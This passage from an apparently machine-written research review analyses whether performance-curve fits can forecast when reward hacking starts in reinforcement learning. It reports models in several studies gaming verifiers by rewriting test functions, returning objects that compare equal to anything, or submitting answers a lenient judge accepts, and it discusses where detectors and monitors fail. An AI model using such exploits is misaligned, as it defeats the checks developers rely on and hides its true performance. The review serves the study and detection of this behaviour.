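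Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, classed 67% of reward hacking onsets as gradual, developing over more than 200 episodes, 24% as sudden, with a transition within 10 to 20 episodes, and 9% as intermittent. An episode is one attempt at a task. Their agents played Atari games, controlled simulated bodies and navigated grids, and none was a language model.

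The labels behind these percentages are weak. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and agreed well. For the rest, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it, a method they call circular. One detector flags abrupt jumps in reward, so the labels may favour sudden onsets. The detectors also lagged behind the hacking by about 12 episodes on average, nearly as long as a sudden transition lasts. The paper gives no rule for assigning an onset to a class.

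The number of episodes raises another doubt. If every combination of the 15 environments, 5 algorithms and 10 seeds was run, each run would average only about 20 episodes, too few to follow a rise over 200 episodes. The episodes were probably sampled from longer runs, and sparse sampling can make a gradual rise look sudden or a continuous one look intermittent. The study supports the modest conclusion that reward hacking begins in more than one pattern, but its percentages can't serve as base rates for language models.

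At least some hack rates eventually saturate, at whatever level the run has reached. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended their runs on an easier set of coding problems from 400 to 800 steps. Hack rates on the test problems were nearly identical at steps 400 and 800, and the differences were small for every seed.

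A total hack rate can also hide one exploit replacing another. In three of the four runs where Lyu and colleagues had favoured the more frequent but less reliable of two exploits, that exploit took hold first. The other followed 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers use the first exploit, a second exploit that the judge accepts more often gains an advantage. The total hack rate can then rise in two stages, and a curve fitted only to the first stage would not predict the second.

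None of these studies fits a sigmoid to the early part of a hack-rate curve and tests it on later steps, and no such test appears to have been published. A sigmoid is still plausible, because the hack rates ramp up and plateau.

### Known loopholes and small models

In all the language-model experiments, the researchers knew the loopholes before training began, and some made the exploits more common. Lyu and colleagues' model produced one of their 14 exploits in only 19 of 174,760 answers. They therefore added examples of the exploits to an earlier stage of training, and runs without these examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. If the relation between exposure and onset held for such rare exploits, they would take thousands of steps to emerge. They would not appear in experiments this short, but they might in a run as long as Khatri and colleagues' 7,400 steps.

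Detectors differ in how well they would catch an exploit that nobody anticipated. Beigi and colleagues define a hack by its result, so a program using a new exploit would count if it failed the complete tests. Deng and colleagues look for a rewritten run_tests() function, so a program that cheated in another way would be labeled "other" or, if it also passed the real tests, "correct". A detector that looks for a known exploit can date only that exploit, and an unknown one could have started earlier.

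Some studies measure hacking only before and after training, so they show that it grew but not when. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the hack rate of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after. Studies that record the timing mostly use models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, in runs of 100 to 400 steps. Beigi and colleagues test models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their runs are also short. Larger models may find exploits sooner because they write more capable code, or later because they solve more problems legitimately. In Prime Intellect's tests, the 3-billion-parameter model hacked slightly later than the 1-billion-parameter one, but the difference is too small to indicate a trend.

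## Whether a performance fit can date the start of exploitation

A compute-performance fit predicts how many answers the verifier will accept. Dating the start of exploitation would also require separating accepted answers that accomplish the task from those that don't. The pass rate counts both, so timing can only be inferred indirectly, from the shape of the curve or from later scores that depart from it.

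### Held-out prompts share the training verifier

Khatri and colleagues measure their curves on held-out problems, which keeps a model from scoring well by memorising answers. But the same verifier grades the training and held-out problems, so many exploits work on both. An object that evaluates as equal to anything can pass the tests for almost any programming problem, and a judge that accepts an opening brace as the answer to a training problem may well accept it on a held-out one. Learning such an exploit raises the held-out curve just as getting better at programming or mathematics would.

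Looking at more of the run's data doesn't solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and can leave correctness impossible to determine. For example, two tasks could have the same prompts, answers and rewards, but with every accepted answer correct in one and a tenth of them wrong in the other. The training program would make identical updates in both, so both would produce the same curve. Telling them apart requires correctness labels from outside the run, which the paper obtains by auditing some of the answers.

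In the coding experiments of Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the incomplete tests used for the reward rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A sigmoid fitted to the first pass rate would have made the run look successful.

True performance also peaked about 60 steps before the run met the study's rule for sustained hacking. In between, more programs passed the reward tests while only partly satisfying the complete tests. Such a run has at least two dates worth predicting, and the rising pass rate doesn't show when true performance starts to fall or when outright hacking becomes common.

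### How exploitation enters the fitted asymptote

If exploitation grows slowly, its gains become part of the fitted curve. Suppose legitimate gains follow a sigmoid from 0.35 to 0.55, and exploits add another 0.06 along a sigmoid with the same midpoint and exponent. The sum is exactly a sigmoid with an asymptote (A) of 0.61. A sigmoid fit would match it perfectly and forecast it accurately, but more than a fifth of the predicted gain would be exploitation. If the two midpoints differ a little, the sum is no longer exactly a sigmoid, but evaluation noise would usually hide the difference.

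The 0.06 in this example is three times the margin that Khatri and colleagues allow for chance differences in A. A developer who follows their advice to look first for choices that raise A would therefore prefer this recipe to one without exploitation that has a ceiling of 0.55.

A faulty verifier doesn't always lead to growing exploitation, however. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a competition between kinds of answer, in which each kind spreads or shrinks according to how often the verifier rewards it. In this model, the fate of wrong answers depends only on

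J = TPR − FPR

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and when it is negative, they take over.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this with test suites that were naturally weak, not deliberately weakened. Such suites accept too many answers but still separate right from wrong on average, so J is well above zero. As the theory predicts, wrongly accepted answers did not increase in any of the three experimental families. Where their share had been flat, it still did not grow when training continued to twice the length. This is good evidence that an ordinary leak can stay harmless for a whole run. It is also evidence against trusting averages, because close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. That reward was concentrated on tasks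 that the researchers could identify without any training.

Both findings can hold because J averages over different kinds of wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.65. If it always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind earns reward more reliably than a correct answer does, and training can make it more common even while other mistakes disappear. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse.

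A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. The review cites a verifier without stored solutions that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. An audit before training could therefore find a J well above zero that later falls close to zero. These rejection rates come from fixed sets of answers, and according to the review, nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

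*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tracks two quantities in runs with systematic verifier errors: the verifier reward, which the model optimises, and the oracle reward, which measures true performance. In some runs the oracle reward rises late but eventually reaches about the same level as with a perfect verifier, while in others it stalls or falls. It can collapse when the model easily learns a pattern that makes the verifier accept wrong answers and that conflicts with the real task. The study defines these outcomes by the oracle reward, which a compute-performance fit leaves out.

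### Discovery of a rare exploit

Training can't reinforce an exploit before the model has produced it. If each rollout has a fixed probability p of containing the exploit, the average wait for its first appearance is 1 / (768 × p) steps, given the standard 768 rollouts per step. That is about 13 steps for p = 10⁻⁴ and about 1,300 for p = 10⁻⁶. At the pace of the standard recipe, 1,300 steps take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, so an exploit that rare would typically appear after the fitting window had opened.

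The early pass rates would look the same in both cases, so no curve fitted to them could tell the cases apart, whatever its formula. When p = 10⁻⁴, the exploit adds at most 0.0001 to the score, even if the verifier accepts it every time, while sampling error in one evaluation can be as large as 0.004. An evaluation with 16,000 answers would contain 1.6 exploits on average in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

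Even if p were known exactly, the date would still be uncertain. After n steps, the probability that the exploit has not yet appeared is about e^(−768np). For p = 10⁻⁶, the exploit has a 5% chance of first appearing before step 67 and a 5% chance of first appearing after step 3,900. The same exploit could therefore first appear thousands of steps apart in two runs with identical settings.

The first appearance of an exploit doesn't mark the onset of exploitation either, because a single reward changes the model very little. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits were rewarded hundreds of times before they became common. The probability p also changes as the model learns other things, so treating it as fixed is reasonable only for a short time.

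### Growth after discovery

As a second illustration, suppose training has begun to reinforce an exploit, and the exploit's log-odds rise by one per unit of time, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. An exploit that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁴ will appear in half of rollouts after 9.2 units, and one that starts at 10⁻⁸ will take 18.4 units.

Suppose also that 60% of the model's honest answers are correct, that the verifier accepts every exploit, and that exploits replace correct and incorrect answers in proportion to how often each occurs. If h is the share of rollouts that contain the exploit, the pass rate is 0.6 + 0.4h and the true success rate is 0.6 × (1 − h).

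| Time units | Exploit share, starting at 10⁻⁴ | Pass rate | True success | Exploit share, starting at 10⁻⁸ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000001% | 0.600 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.00015% | 0.600 |
| 9.2 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.01% | 0.600 |
| 12 | 94% | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.16% | 0.601 |
| 18.4 | 99.99% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 50% | 0.800 |

After 5 units, the exploit has added about 0.006 to the pass rate in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Both amounts are well within the 0.02 margin, but the first run is 4.2 units from onset and the second is 13.4. A fit to either set of scores would forecast a stable plateau at 0.6.

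The date when exploitation starts depends on the exploit's starting probability and how fast that probability grows. Making the exploit ten times rarer adds 2.3 units to the wait, and halving the growth speed doubles the wait. An ordinary sigmoid fit estimates neither the starting probability nor the growth speed, because its midpoint and exponent describe the much larger honest gains.

Some evidence supports steady growth in log-odds as a rough model. Prime Intellect found that each doubling of a planted word's starting frequency saved about 3 to 5 steps for words that began above 1%, which would make one time unit about 4 to 7 steps in its runs. But the speed isn't constant. Rarer words took disproportionately long, and in Deng and colleagues' simulator the speed depends on what the model samples at each step.

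### What a performance fit can contribute

A performance fit might help date the start of exploitation because it shows when gains on the intended task are running out. Improvement on the task and an exploit compete for influence over each update, so the exploit may gain more once there is little left to learn. Prime Intellect's experiments give this idea some support. One added a rule that no word could contain the letter v, while still secretly rewarding the word "silver". The rule limited how far the model could improve at the stated task, and the exploit spread further, even though the rule should have discouraged it.

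But in the same experiments, a plateau didn't show when hacking would start. Even when no honest gains were left before step 1, "silver" took about 50 steps to appear in half of the answers. It took only slightly longer in a setting where the task score could still climb from 0.67 to 0.95. Hacking therefore didn't require a plateau, and didn't closely follow one. The fit also detects a plateau only in accepted answers. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, true performance stopped improving near step 100 while the accepted score kept rising, so a developer waiting for the curve to flatten would still have been waiting throughout the decline in true performance.

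A more practical use of the fit is to compare later scores with its forecast. If the pass rate rises clearly above the extended curve, something has changed, and the developer can read some of the newly accepted answers. This takes almost no extra work and could catch an exploit that nobody had thought to look for.

The signal comes late. In the growth illustration, an exploit has to reach 5% of rollouts before it adds 0.02 to the pass rate. If the honest pass rate were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the exploit would have to reach 20%, because most of the answers it replaced would have passed anyway. From 5%, the exploit needs only another 2.9 time units to reach half of rollouts. At the speed of Prime Intellect's runs, that takes 13 to 21 steps, while Khatri and colleagues evaluate only every 100 steps. The comparison is loose because Prime Intellect used a learning rate 200 times higher than theirs,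 and a slower rise would leave more time to react.

A score can also rise above the forecast for reasons other than exploitation. The model may have learned a skill that a group of harder problems requires, as in the earlier mixture example, or more of its answers may be finishing within the length limit. Exploitation can also grow without raising the score above the forecast. If the model uses an exploit only on problems it could already solve, the pass rate stays the same while true success falls. A developer should therefore inspect a run that exceeds its forecast, but shouldn't assume that a run that doesn't is free of exploitation.

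Once hacking is frequent enough to measure, the developer can fit a curve to the hack rate itself. Suppose a detector flags 1% of 768 rollouts at step 100 and 3% of another 768 at step 120. If the log-odds keep rising with the same slope, hacking will reach half of rollouts around step 182. But the slope is uncertain because it is estimated from only about 8 and 23 flagged rollouts. Raising or lowering it by one standard error moves the estimate to about step 165 or step 220. Measuring at every step would narrow this range.

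Such a forecast is untested and would share some of the performance fit's weaknesses. The hack rate can level off below 100%, as it did near 65% in the runs of Beigi and colleagues, and early data can't determine that level. The fit also needs a detector for the exploit, and it can't start until hacking is visible.

### Laws that include a decline

Before sigmoid fits came into use, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how optimisation damages true performance. It examined training against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward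 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured true reward with the 6-billion-parameter reward model.

True reward first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, they describe it with

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. True reward is zero at the start by definition. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and reward returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far.

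A rising sigmoid has no such peak, which would be a problem even if a developer could measure true performance perfectly. The next table uses a sigmoid fitted through the true rewards at distances 1, 2 and 4, with α = 3, β = 1 and distance assumed to grow in proportion to compute.

| Distance d | True reward | Fitted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 6.45 | 6.45 |
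| 7.4 (peak) | 7.39 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 6.18 | 9.04 |
| 20.1 | 0.00 | 9.89 |

Within the fitting window, the sigmoid and true reward never differ by more than about 0.02. Beyond it, the sigmoid continues towards an asymptote of 11.7, while true reward falls back to where it began. The window extends past the sigmoid's fitted midpoint, so the check recommended earlier would not reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues' formula can represent the decline, but it places the peak at a distance d rather than a date. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. The peak in the table comes at about step 740 if d rises by 0.01 per step, and at about step 1,480 if it rises by 0.005. Predicting a date would therefore also require forecasting how fast the recipe moves the model and converting steps into GPU-hours.

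The same study's comparison of model sizes shows why this conversion matters. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, but the larger model had moved less after the same number of steps, so its peak would come later in the run. Adding a KL penalty also slowed this movement without improving the true reward at a given KL divergence, and the researchers compare its effect to stopping early.

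The peak is also sensitive to the constants. With α/β = 3, overestimating the ratio by 10% moves the predicted peak 35% further away. Estimating α and β requires measurements of true reward, which a developer who tracks only the verifier doesn't have. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score that training optimised was harder to predict than the true score. They could not find a satisfactory fit for the proxy score, and their extrapolations of it to larger distances were too low.

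The rise-and-fall formula has also fit well outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They show that the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as

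√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The two limits have different sources. A model that stays close to its starting point can't select very unusual answers, and a proxy trained on few comparisons can't identify the best ones. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data are the tighter limit, and moving further brings no guaranteed benefit and a risk of overoptimisation.

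To test the law, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true reward followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of at least 0.947 in every setting. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies.

The law implies that more data delays overoptimisation only slightly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies log M by about 2. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed, a run could continue for about 40% more steps with 500 times the data. This estimate combines results from different methods. Aouad and colleagues selected the best of many answers or reweighted a fixed set, and they leave tests with actual training to future work.

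Neither law transfers directly to a verifier, a program that checks answers. A verifier doesn't learn from comparisons, so M has no obvious counterpart, and a single loophole can make its errors appear much more abruptly than a reward model's. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating. Their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warn that such manipulation could cause phase changes that break the trends.

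### Measurements that carry timing information

The most useful addition to a performance fit is a check of task success that doesn't affect the reward, such as a more complete set of tests or a human review of sampled answers. A gap between the pass rate and this check can then be seen while the pass rate still looks normal. If an exploit occurs in 1% of answers, an audit of 300 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of finding it, provided the auditor can recognise it. In the growth illustration, the exploit reaches 1% of answers 4.6 time units before onset, while the excess in the pass rate becomes visible 2.9 units before onset.

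*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a gap to date onset in runs with deliberately biased rewards. The researchers look for the first step at which the gap between biased and clean reward and the amount of shortcut behaviour both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most common date, and report the earliest and latest as an interval. The interval is useful because exploitation that emerges gradually has no single correct starting step. Onset also varied substantially with the type of bias, so a date measured for one loophole is weak evidence of when exploitation of another would start.

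The starting probability of known exploits also gives information about when exploitation will start, but measuring it takes many samples for rare exploits. If an exploit doesn't appear in n answers, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes 3 million answers, the number generated in 3,900 training steps in the standard setup. At that point, the measurement takes as much sampling as waiting for the exploit to appear.

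EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries to reduce the computation this takes by using importance sampling. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, count the exploits that follow, and give less weight to those that follow openings the model was unlikely to write itself. To get natural-sounding openings, they fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then have it generate its own reasoning.

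At the first checkpoint, this method gave an estimated exploit rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹, while direct sampling gave 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. In the growth illustration, an error of that size would put the predicted onset 11.5 time units too late. The estimates failed partly because early exploits seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, nearly two-thirds of them contained no reasoning about exploits, so openings that discussed exploits did not reflect how they usually arose.

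The trend was more informative than the level. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of answers from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, since the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on worked examples rather than reinforcement learning, and the method can't estimate an exploit that nobody has listed.

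Finally, a developer can repeat the run or make smaller reference runs in the same environment, as Deng and colleagues did for their simulator. Repeated runs show how much the onset varies, which a single curve can't. If onsets have a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical value, as their runs suggest, the average of five runs estimates the typical onset to within about 20%. More runs would improve that estimate, but the next run would still typically differ from the average by about 45%. A useful forecast would therefore give the probability of onset by each step, so the developer can choose a stopping point based on how much risk is acceptable.
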